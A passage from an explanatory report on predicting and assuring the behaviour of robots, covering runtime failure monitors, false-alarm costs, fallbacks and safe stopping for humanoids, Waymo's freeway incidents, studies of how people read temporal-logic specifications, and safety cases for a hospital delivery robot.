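| Failure | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

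Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and the network had been right on three quarters of the rejected images. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, so the condition and novelty monitors hardly did better than chance. The network often found the runway from outside the planned approach and sometimes missed it from inside. An alarm from a condition monitor means that the robot is outside the conditions in which its maker promised it would work, which is a good reason to stop it but weak evidence that it is about to fail.

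The monitors differed more when Dario and colleagues degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. The condition monitor could not detect these changes because it received only the aircraft's position and angles. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The novelty monitor rejected every image, while the failure monitor caught only 6% of the errors. A failure monitor depends on the network it monitors, so noise that disrupts the network can disrupt the monitor too.

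Novelty monitors can also reject images that the network gets right and miss ones that it gets wrong. In the thickest fog, this one rejected 95% of the images, although the network was still right on 71%. Under a moderate frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of the images, and the novelty and failure monitors together caught fewer than a third of those errors.

### Inside a failure detector

Much recent work on failure detection concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines two scores, needs no examples of failure, and lengthens each computing step by only 1% to 2%.

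The first score measures whether the robot's plans are consistent. These models plan a short series of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again from new camera images, so the end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. For movement in one direction, the score is

$$s=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\lvert a_{\text{old}}-a_{\text{new}}\rvert}{v}$$

where $a$ is the planned position at each shared step and $v$ is the distance the new plan covers over those steps. Dividing by $v$ makes a mismatch count for more during slow, precise work. If the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres and the new one at 10, 13 and 16, the mean difference is 1 centimetre, $v$ is 6 and the score is 0.17. If the new plan instead turns back to 10, 7 and 4, the score is 0.83.

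A single change of plan may be sensible, so the detector smooths the score by adding 90% of the previous smoothed score to 10% of the new raw score. This delays the alarm. If the raw score jumped from 0.17 to 0.83 and stayed there, the smoothed score would take seven plans to pass a threshold of 0.5, or 3.5 seconds at two plans a second.

The second score measures how unusual the network's internal values are. Before deployment, engineers run the training data through the network and record the mean $\mu$ of its last-layer values $f$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. During a run, the detector computes

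$$D^2=(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for correlations. Suppose two values usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above their means, $D^2$ is 4.4. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, $D^2$ is 40, because that combination hardly ever occurs. The detector computes a distance for each movement in the plan and uses the largest.

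Either score can trigger the alarm. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold by conformal prediction from 20 successful runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of such runs. With so few runs, each threshold is the highest score in any of them, so one odd run can make the detector much less sensitive. With two scores, the combined rate of false alarms could approach 10% even if both thresholds work as intended.

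The paper reports tests of the detector on six tasks with physical robots and two models. The table omits one task because the paper gives identical threshold results for both models on it, which looks like a copying error.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
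| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

A deployer could not have predicted one row from the row before it. Some of the rates also come from very few runs. Judging by the paper's accuracy figures, only about one successful X-VLA run on the Stack T task remained after calibration, so the 0% false-alarm rate there is very weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

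The score for inconsistent plans tends to catch jerky, erratic movement, while the score for unusual internal values more often catches a robot repeating the same failed action. Seligmann and colleagues warn that both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. A hospital robot that drives smoothly to the wrong ward might therefore trigger no alarm. They also state that the detector offers no formal safety guarantee and that deployments around people can't rely on it alone.

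An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split a network's internal values into features and name each after a fact, such as "gripper near bowl". They keep a name only if it fits on runs that weren't used to choose it. Suppose a gripper closes short of a bowl. If the feature for "closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy began to close too early, rather than misjudging where the bowl was. A porter can do little with this, but the maker can use it to decide what to retrain.

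### How early the alarm comes

A detector that recognises a spill after it has happened may save time, but it is too late to protect the patient. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measured when alarms arrive. They trained a simple formula that uses a network's internal values to estimate how much of the task remains, and raised an alarm when the robot fell too far behind schedule. If successful runs take 60 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 30 seconds. If the formula estimates that 80% remains at that point, the score is 0.3, the difference between the two fractions.

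In simulation, the detector had caught 19% of failures by halfway through the time allowed, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end, with false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Alarms came on average 60% of the way through, which would be six minutes into a ten-minute delivery. This average doesn't show whether the robot had already made its mistake, such as dropping a tray, before the alarm came.

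The detector was also tested on a physical arm. Its score there is the chance that it rates a moment after a failure as worse than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.78 overall but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, where a few spilled beans may hardly change the image. Surprisingly, versions trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the beans. Each task had only 20 runs, so neither bean score gives a hospital strong evidence.

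### Alarms that cost more than they save

Suppose the hospital's robot fails on 2% of its 1,200 deliveries a month, and a detector catches 64% of the failures with false alarms on 5% of good deliveries. Each month, the porters would get about 15 real alarms and 59 false ones. Porters who find nothing wrong four times out of five will probably start to ignore the alarms or respond slowly, in which case fewer than 64% of the failures would get a prompt response.

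False alarms also take up time. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculate the highest rate of false alarms at which acting on them is still worthwhile. A simplified version of their formula is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C}$$

where $p$ is the share of deliveries that fail, $d$ the share of failures the detector catches, $S$ the time saved by catching one and $C$ the time lost to a false alarm. If a caught failure saves the hospital ten minutes and a false alarm wastes five, $f^*$ is 2.6%. The detector's actual rate is 5%, so the hospital would save about two and a half hours a month and lose nearly five.

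Reliable robots need especially good monitors, because when few deliveries fail, nearly all alarms will be false unless the monitor rarely flags a successful delivery. In simulations of two capable robot policies, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a detector that recognised every failure immediately was worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. In their cost model, the robot stops and restarts the task after each alarm.

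This result covers only failures that waste time, because every failed run in the simulations ended when the robot ran out of time. A broken hip is much worse than a late tray, so if catching a failure prevents an injury, $S$ is far larger and the hospital can accept many more false alarms. The hospital can also have a moderately high score slow the robot down and only a very high score call a porter. The porters would then get fewer alarms, and a larger share of them would be real.

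### Fallbacks

In vehicle safety, a fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a *minimum risk condition*, a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable, such as being parked at the roadside. For the hospital's robot, this might mean standing against the wall in a wide part of the corridor. Stopping on the spot is simpler, but the robot may then block an emergency team.

Better fallbacks usually take longer. If the nearest wide place is 6 metres away and the robot drives there at half a metre per second, it needs 12 seconds. If the alarm comes five seconds before trouble, the robot can only stop where it is. The fallback also needs parts that still work. A robot whose map is out of date can perhaps pull over using its scanner, but a robot whose scanner has failed should not try.

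Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how often a fallback could still rescue the task. They saved the state of each simulated run at regular intervals, then restarted it many times from each saved state. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had a saved state from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go if necessary and backed away, raised this to 34. In other tests, the same recovery made success less likely. The hospital should therefore ask the maker for trials of the fallback itself, started from many points along a delivery.

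### Can this humanoid stop safely?

The red emergency button on a fixed industrial arm cuts the power, and the arm stays where it is. *Knowing Their Limits* (2026), an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, explains that a humanoid needs power to balance, so without it the robot collapses and may hurt whoever it falls on. Engineers therefore have the robot return to a neutral standing pose first, so that staff can attach a harness and then switch it off. But moving to that pose can also be dangerous if the robot is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people.

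In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens, turn this problem into a definition. For a robot in state $x$, which includes its posture, movement and position, let

$$V(x)=\Pr(\text{reaches the standing pose in time, with no fall or collision}\mid x)$$

when the fallback starts in that state. The state is *safely stoppable* if $V(x)$ is at least a chosen level $\alpha$, say 0.95. The answer depends on the fallback as well as the robot, so a better fallback can make more states stoppable.

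Nobody can calculate $V$ exactly for a humanoid with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues estimate it in simulation:

1. Record the robot doing its ordinary job.
2. Put a simulated robot into states taken from the recording, trigger the fallback in each, and note whether it reaches the pose safely.
3. Train a neural network to predict the outcome from the state.
4. Find where the predictions are worst, test more states there, and train again.

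The last step matters because most states are easy. In simulation, after 17 rounds and 7,339 tested states, the monitor recognised 87.9% of the unsafe ones. A monitor trained on about as many evenly spaced states recognised 78.3%, but those states came from 30 recordings instead of 54, so some of the gap may be due to less varied training data. Training on evenly spaced states from all 54 recordings raised the figure to 89.2%, but required 12,564 states.

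For the demonstration, a Unitree G1 humanoid picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across the room and put it down. An augmented-reality headset added virtual surroundings, so the team could check for collisions in software without the robot hitting anything. The predicted danger was low while the robot walked and rose sharply when it picked up or put down the object. Most unsafe stops involved the upper body hitting something while the legs stood still, because the fallback does not account for nearby objects. A factory could reduce this danger by leaving more space around the conveyor.

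On five new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. It would have raised an alarm in 30% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely. Spacing the samples evenly gave similar results, at 93.3% and 77.3%, but used two thirds more data. The paper describes labelling the recorded states by replaying them in the simulator, so these figures appear to measure agreement with simulated stops, not with stops by the physical robot.

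Sun and colleagues report that a stricter threshold raises the share of unsafe states recognised to over 99%, which they argue meets the requirements of SIL 2, a level of reliability in industrial safety standards. That figure comes from simulation, and at that threshold the monitor also rejected 38% of safe states. The monitor's accuracy also depends on floor friction. When they raised the simulated friction beyond the usual range, the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped where it would otherwise have slid slightly.

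The monitor currently warns a human operator, and making it trigger the stop automatically is left for future work. The robot has to stop, or move somewhere safer, while $V$ is still high, because once a state is unstoppable, pressing the stop button may cause the fall the operator wants to prevent.

### Robotaxis on closed freeways

Waymo develops the software for its driverless taxis and runs a large fleet of them in American cities. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. The cars passed ramp-closure signs, cones and flashing lights. The software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June, Waymo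 recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (2026), but it was still developing a fix.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. It acted after the cars had repeatedly entered work zones and a video had shown one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to the same article. The bar will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Within days, Waymo had halted freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all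 US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year.

Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that by Waymo's own analysis its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo also says that the incidents behind the November ban caused no collisions or injuries, in which case they would not be counted as injury crashes in that comparison.

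Even the number of entries per mile would have hidden the problem, because very few of the 270 million miles can have included a closed ramp. Thirteen entries over that distance is about one per 21 million miles. But if the cars met, say, 20 closed ramps on that day in May and drove through seven, they failed at more than a third of them. The cars also run the same software, so if one makes a mistake, others that meet the same signs will probably make it too.

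Waymo's average safety record can help a passenger judge whether an ordinary trip is safer with Waymo than with a human driver. But people responsible for a freeway with night-time roadworks could learn almost nothing from it about what the cars would do there. They needed to know how many closures the cars had encountered and how many they had entered.

California responded with an operating condition that bars the cars from freeways. Anyone can check whether a car is complying, but the condition also rules out every freeway trip that would have met no roadworks. A narrower rule, such as "no freeways with a closure on the route", would allow most of those trips, but it would work only if the cars could reliably find out about closures.

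### When the monitor has the same blind spot

A monitor that relied on the cars' recognition of construction zones would have raised no alarm whenever that recognition failed. A list of closures from the road authority doesn't depend on the cameras, though it may be out of date. A monitor on the hospital robot can fail in the same way. If builders close a corridor with a sheet of clear plastic, the robot's laser may miss it, as it can miss a glass door. If it does, the scans will still match the map, and a monitor that compares the two will raise no alarm.

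A monitor gives less protection the more often it makes the same mistakes as the robot. Suppose each misses one barrier in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same barrier only once in 10,000. If the monitor uses the same scans and misses everything the robot misses, both will fail once in 100, so the monitor adds no protection. If half of the robot's misses also get past the monitor, both will fail once in 200. A second program that reads the same sensor may therefore help much less than having the builders phone the porters' desk.

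A month without alarms could mean that conditions were fine or that the monitor missed problems. To find out which, the hospital can stage problems with the robot at low speed and a porter beside it. It can dim the lights, hang up plastic sheeting or cover part of the scanner, and count how often the alarm goes off. By the zero-failure formula, ten detections out of ten would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%, while 59 out of 59 would lower that limit to 5%. The staged barriers should be made of the materials the hospital's builders use, because a monitor that detects a row of orange cones may still miss a plastic sheet.

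## What people can predict from specifications, test results and conditions

A proof, a failure rate or a list of operating conditions makes a robot more predictable only if people can use it to work out what the robot will do. To test whether they can, researchers have to give them the information, ask them to predict the robot's behaviour, and compare the predictions with what the robot does.

A hospital could run such a study with its porters. It would film the robot in the corridor and pause each clip just before the robot meets a bed or a visitor. Half the porters, picked at random, would read the list of operating conditions before watching the clips. All the porters would predict whether the robot will wait or drive on, and say how sure they are. If those who read the list predict no better than the others, the list isn't helping with this question.

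Confidence matters as well as accuracy. Suppose a porter predicts 60% of the clips correctly but is always 90% sure. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A colleague who has no idea what the robot will do and answers "50%" every time scores 0.25. The study also needs a simple rule as a baseline. If the robot waits in 70% of the clips, always answering "wait" is right 70% of the time.

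If 2% of deliveries fail, 40 randomly chosen clips will contain about one failure, which is too few to show who can foresee failures. The hospital would have to add clips of past or staged failures.

### Judging what a specification allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell from a specification in signal temporal logic whether a robot's plans will be safe and complete the task. Their 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and members of formal methods research groups. Each judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents.

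Participants saw the starting positions and a specification for blue's plan, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that every such plan would win, that no plan could meet the specification, or that some plans would meet it and still lose. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and those with the best scores earned a further $25.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the study were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. (A participant could also spot a bad specification and still lose the point by giving the wrong reason, so the score may understate how often people noticed that something was wrong.)

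Participants erred towards approval. They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong more often than right when it allowed blue to lose, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A nurse could make the same mistake with a specification that requires only that the robot eventually reach Ward 4. The nurse might picture the usual route and approve the specification, although it also allows a route through the waiting room.

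This bias makes a review much less useful. Suppose 10% of the specifications a hospital receives are faulty, and its reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. Then 7.7% of the approved specifications are faulty, down from 10%. If the reviewer approved only 20% of the faulty ones, the figure would be 2.7%.

People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people are a small group, and according to the paper, experts in formal methods don't often check specifications by hand. Still, a hospital that consults an expert should ask for reasons and counterexamples, since the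 expert may be about as confident when wrong as when right.

Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications written as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't detectably harder either, although all of them were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. People seem to struggle mainly with working out everything that a rule permits, whichever format they read it in.

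Researchers have mostly assumed that people can interpret specifications written in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors. If a maker advertises "human-readable" specifications, a deployer should therefore ask who has been tested on reading them and how well those people understood them.

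Siu and colleagues don't apply the 45% figure to real robots because the game was new to everyone, participants had no sense of how often specifications are valid, and nobody would be hurt if they were wrong. They propose remedies for others to test, such as asking people which of several specifications is valid, showing example runs beside each specification, and training people to look for ways to break rules, as auditors do. A falsification program could supply the example runs. A nurse might never think of the waiting room when reading a specification, but would probably object if she saw a simulated robot drive through it.

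### Reading a formula and writing one

People need to know what a formula means before they can judge what it allows. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying misunderstandings of linear temporal logic after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to the logic. They tested students taking a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before.

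| Group | Wrong when turning formulas into English | Wrong when turning English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". The hospital's requirement is "always, if the robot is loaded, it eventually delivers". Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment, so if the robot starts the day empty, the formula is true even if the robot loses every tray afterwards.

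When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students misunderstood "until". The formula for "the robot holds the tray until a nurse takes it" requires that a nurse eventually takes it, but these students treated such formulas as if the second event might never happen. They would expect less of the robot than its specification requires. Someone who wrote a specification with the same misunderstanding might demand something the robot can't guarantee, since it doesn't control whether a nurse comes.

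People did better when Greenman and colleagues gave them one sequence of events and asked whether it satisfied a formula. About one in eight answers from the 57 students showed a misunderstanding. Judging one sequence is easier than judging every possible plan, as the capture-the-flag study required. It is also closer to what a porter does with a list of operating conditions, which is to judge whether one corridor meets them on one morning. This is some reason to expect people to do better with conditions than with specifications, though neither study tested operating conditions.

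Arranging a long formula in levels may also help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) proposes a notation in which the top level gives the order of the subtasks and the lower levels define each one. For the hospital, the top level might require the robot to deliver the linen first, then the meals and the antibiotics in either order. Below that, a separate line for each item would specify where to collect and leave it.

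In an online study, 20 people with technical backgrounds read formulas for a robot arm that sorts blocks and matched each to one of four English descriptions. They were right 65.0% of the time with ordinary formulas and 86.3% with layered ones. They also answered faster with the layered formulas, averaging 47.1 seconds per question instead of 78.3.

The improvement is large, but the study was small, with only four tasks. Luo and Liu also excluded five of the original 25 people for low scores, which they took as a sign of not understanding the logic. The results therefore describe readers who had already grasped the basics, which many ward staff would not have. The two versions of each task were not exactly equivalent, so differences in content may explain some of the gain.

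Siu and colleagues found no such benefit from changing the format, perhaps because their participants had to work out what could happen if a robot obeyed a formula, while Luo and Liu's had to recognise what a formula means. A clearer notation may help a nurse confirm that the linen comes before the meals without helping the nurse notice that the specification allows a route through the waiting room.

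### Test results, self-reports and trust

Studies of how people respond to a robot's test results often measure trust. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, survey ways to help people trust autonomous systems to the right degree. They distinguish evidence meant for certification, such as formal verification results, from signals meant to influence users, and note that users often can't relate to the certification evidence.

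Trusting a robot is a poor substitute for being able to predict what it will do. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust that people reported, but their behaviour towards the system did not match. A hospital that shows its porters the robot's success rate and then gives them a questionnaire may learn that they feel better about the robot, but it won't learn whether they will step in at the right moments. Israelsen and Ahmed recommend looking at what people do, such as whether they rely on a system too much or switch it off too early.

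The same caution applies to robots that estimate their own chance of success. Suppose the corridor robot displays its chance of completing each delivery without help. If 2% of deliveries fail and the display always reads 98%, the figure is right on average, but the porter can't use it to identify the riskier trips. If the display reads 99.6% when the floor is dry and the corridor uncrowded, and 89% otherwise, the porter can carry urgent medicines by hand when it reads 89%.

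The number on the second display depends on the same two facts as the rule "dry floor, no crowd", but the porter can't see why it fell or check whether it should have. So besides making sure the display is accurate, the hospital should compare the forecasts of porters who see it with those of porters who don't.

### Learning by watching

Staff can also learn to predict a robot by watching it work. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) analysed 16 practice search-and-rescue missions in which teams of wheeled or tracked, legged and flying robots looked for objects such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin. Twelve of these missions, all with ground robots, formed a controlled experiment. An operator could direct the robots in six of them, but could only watch and confirm what the robots had found in the other six.

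With an operator's help, the robots found 90 of 96 objects. Without help they found 81, which seems to include two found after time ran out. The operators said that they thought better of the robots after watching them and would intervene less in future, which was probably a useful correction. One recalled that during an earlier run in a cave, operators who lacked confidence in the robots had taken control and made them roll over, damaging their hardware.

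Both operators had about 100 runs of experience with the system, yet one still expected the robots' choice of paths to leave them too little time to cover the course. The robots covered it quickly, and the operator said afterwards, "I think I predicted incorrectly". The operators also reported that they could not always understand the robots' behaviour, even after successful missions.

What people learn also depends on which runs they see. On the second of the three courses, the robots found seven of 16 objects in one unassisted mission and 14 within the time limit in another. In the worse run, a robot got through a narrow gap but did not continue exploring. An operator who had watched only the better run might have relied on the robots too much.

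Robinson and colleagues interviewed the operators after each run and did not score forecasts made beforehand, so the study can't show how well the operators could predict the robots. One operator wasn't surprised by a robot's choice of direction because "Sometimes, it's a 50/50 call". Being unsurprised can be mistaken in an interview for having known which way the robot would go, but an honest forecast of 50% beforehand would have shown that the operator didn't know. The operators also always directed the robots on a course before watching them on it, so some of their growing confidence may have come from knowing the course.

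The study had only two operators, both experts, so it is weak evidence about porters. A hospital could learn more with little effort by having new staff write down what they expect the robot to do at each junction during their first few shifts, then checking whether their forecasts improve and where they don't.

### What practitioners ask for

Interviews show what people would like to know about a robot, which may differ from what would help them predict its behaviour. For *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots*, Emaminejad and Akhavian (2023) interviewed 11 professionals at five American construction companies, from chief executives to site superintendents. Many stressed that a robot must do its job efficiently and without errors. Interviewees wanted a proof of concept, tests that find the robot's limitations, a way for people to override it, and hands-on training in surroundings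 similar to a building site.

Most of these requests would help with prediction. A test that finds a robot's limits measures its margins, and training in a realistic setting lets people watch the robot in conditions like their own. But interviewees also suggested that case studies and sales pitches about successes elsewhere could build trust. These might reassure a site manager without helping them predict what the robot would do on their site. Some interviewees had never seen a robot in use, and Emaminejad and Akhavian showed every interviewee a short video, so part of what they said is a guess about their future needs.

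For *From complexity to commercial readiness*, Moe and Greenberg (2025) interviewed 16 professionals who work on mobile robots, including warehouse robots and self-driving vehicles, and some described what customers want. One said that a robot has to run for hundreds or thousands of hours before something breaks. Another said that customers "do not care how the technology works" as long as it does the job efficiently, safely and at a reasonable cost. Several called for controls simple enough for anyone to use.

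A customer who doesn't care how a robot works may still need to know what it can recognise. Of the 12 robots that the interviewees had worked on, five did not distinguish people from other obstacles and five recognised people but treated them all alike. Only two, both self-driving vehicles, could tell different kinds of people apart. A hospital porter might reasonably but wrongly expect one of the first five to give a patient on crutches more room than a laundry trolley. A sentence on the hospital's notice, such as "The robot treats people like any other obstacle", would probably correct that expectation, whereas a failure rate or a list of floor and lighting conditions would not.

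People who test robots also have trouble predicting their behaviour. In *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues analysed interviews with ten robotics practitioners. Four described their intuition as an important tool for testing and debugging. Five thought that simulation was not realistic enough and that the only way to test a robot was to run it. One described hardware that unexpectedly began to produce strange sensor data at −30°C.

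Another difficulty was deciding whether a robot had behaved correctly. Afzal and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops five centimetres from its target, which might or might not count as a failure. One tester found it hard to tell bad behaviour from behaviour that was correct but strange, and another wished for a standard process for assessing a robot. A hospital that scores its porters' forecasts will have the same problem, so it should ask them to predict things that anyone can see on the film, such as whether the robot waited.

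None of these interviews measured how well people predicted a robot's behaviour, and the information people prefer may not help them do so. In the capture-the-flag study, participants preferred the plain-English format but did no better with it. A hospital could give its staff the documents they ask for without improving their predictions.

### Comparing the three kinds of information

None of these studies compares how accurately separate groups predict the same robot's behaviour from a specification, a test record or a list of operating conditions. The scored experiments tested students, researchers and volunteers on formulas, a grid game and descriptions of block sorting. The evidence from robots at work comes from interviews. People do badly at judging specifications, but these studies don't show that they would do better with test records or operating conditions. A porter who reads "at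 most five people nearby" may picture an ordinary morning and approve, just as participants in the game pictured a winning plan.

A study that directly compared proofs, test records and lists of operating conditions would need several types of question, because each kind of information suits some questions better than others. A test record should help people most in forecasting how many deliveries will fail next month, and a proof should help them most in predicting what the robot will never do. A list of conditions should help them identify risky trips. A single overall score would depend mostly on how many questions of each type the study included.

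It would also need a lot of people. Suppose porters' scores vary as much as those in the capture-the-flag study, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8\times 20}{10}\right)^2\approx 63$$

porters, or 189 for three groups. With ten in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points. Few hospitals have enough porters for this, but a maker could run the study across many sites. Alternatively, each porter could use all three kinds of information in turn, which would remove much of the variation between people. The researchers would then have to vary the order, because a porter who has read the list of conditions can't forget it before seeing the test record.

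## Combining the evidence and handing it to the deployer

Proofs, trials, margin tests and monitors support different claims about a robot. A *safety case* combines them in a structured argument. Its author starts with a claim about the robot's safety, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the main one.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, whose fields included nuclear power, railways and aviation. The participants expected a case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, to cover fallbacks as well as normal operation, and to provide evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's job. One of the workshop's examples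 was a wheeled robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. Engineers formally verify the program that monitors its safety. But the mission also depends on the robot having a detailed map, its charger being outside the room and radiation levels staying stable, and somebody at the plant has to check these conditions.

### A small safety case for the corridor robot

The hospital's main claim might be that the robot is safe enough to carry medicines and linen on Wards 1 to 6 when the floor is dry, the lights are on and at most five people are nearby. Late antibiotics can harm a patient, so the case has to cover late deliveries as well as collisions.

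| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot touches a person, it is at rest | Stopping-distance proof | Braking of at least 1 m/s², nobody faster than 1.5 m/s, sensors that detect everyone |
| At most 2% of deliveries fail | One failure in 236 trial deliveries | Later deliveries resemble the trials |
| The robot works throughout the listed conditions | Margin tests on slippery floors and in dim light | Testers varied the factors that matter |
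| The robot stops if an assumption fails | A monitor that detected 59 staged problems out of 59 | Staged problems resemble real ones |

The hospital's operating conditions allow some floors that the proof does not cover. They permit any floor on which the robot brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared or better, because in the margin tests it stopped 0.63 metres from a stationary dummy at that braking rate. The proof covers people who walk towards the robot, and it assumes braking of at least 1 metre per second squared. On a floor that allows only 0.8, a robot that keeps the proof's clearance of 2.51 metres could still be moving at about 0.3 metres per second when it touches someone. The maker can increase the clearance to 3.07 metres, or the hospital can exclude floors that allow less than 1 metre per second squared. An engineer who reviewed only the proof or only the margin tests would have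 found nothing wrong, because both are correct.

The argument that joins the claims needs checking too. All four claims could be true of a robot that stops in front of a fire exit, so the case needs another claim about where the robot may stop. But every claim adds a chance of error. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of four claims, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

### When proof, simulation and physical tests disagree

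If an engineer makes a mistake in a model, a simulator or the wording of a requirement, a verification tool will produce a precise result that may not apply to the real robot or the intended requirement. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) proposes *corroborative verification*, in which engineers examine the same requirement by proof, simulation and physical experiment and use each method to check the others. Proof is the most thorough of the three and experiment the most realistic, with simulation in between.

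Their case study concerned BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to a person, which they considered the most critical part of a shared manufacturing task. They based the requirements on relevant safety standards, then built three set-ups:

1. For the proof, they wrote a model of the handover by hand, including timing and probabilities, and checked it with the program PRISM.
2. For the simulation, they ran the robot's real code with a simulated co-worker. Some tests came from a model of the task and others were random, and small programs checked automatically whether each run met the requirements.
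3. For the experiments, they used the physical robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

The results conflicted at first. Webster and colleagues used the conflicts to correct their models and requirements, and repeated the process until the three methods agreed. They explain that a check may fail because the robot's design is faulty, the model misrepresents the robot, or the requirement was translated incorrectly into a formula.

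The hospital could meet the same problem. Suppose a model checker and a simulator both predict that 98% of trays will arrive within ten minutes, but only 90 out of 100 do in a trial. If the true rate were 98%, fewer than one in 10,000 trials of that size would have so many late trays, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the robot takes a needlessly long route when it meets a bed, which is a design fault. Perhaps the models leave out the wait for the lift when porters hold it at mealtimes. Or the modellers may have counted the ten minutes from when the robot leaves its dock, while the nurses count from when they press the call button. In that case the robot and the models may be working as intended, but the hospital and the maker have been discussing different requirements.

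Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if engineers adjusted one to match another. If they lengthen the simulated wait for the lift until the simulator also gives 90%, its match with those 100 deliveries shows only that the adjustment worked. They need to use the simulator to predict the results of a new week of deliveries, then check the prediction. The methods can also all omit the same thing, such as a glass door that nobody thought to include.

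Using three methods on every part of a robot would be expensive. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, recommends ranking components by how much assurance they need and concentrating the strongest methods on the most critical. For the corridor robot, the most critical components would be the brakes, the person detection and the safety filter, rather than the screen that shows arrival times.

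### What the maker must tell the hospital

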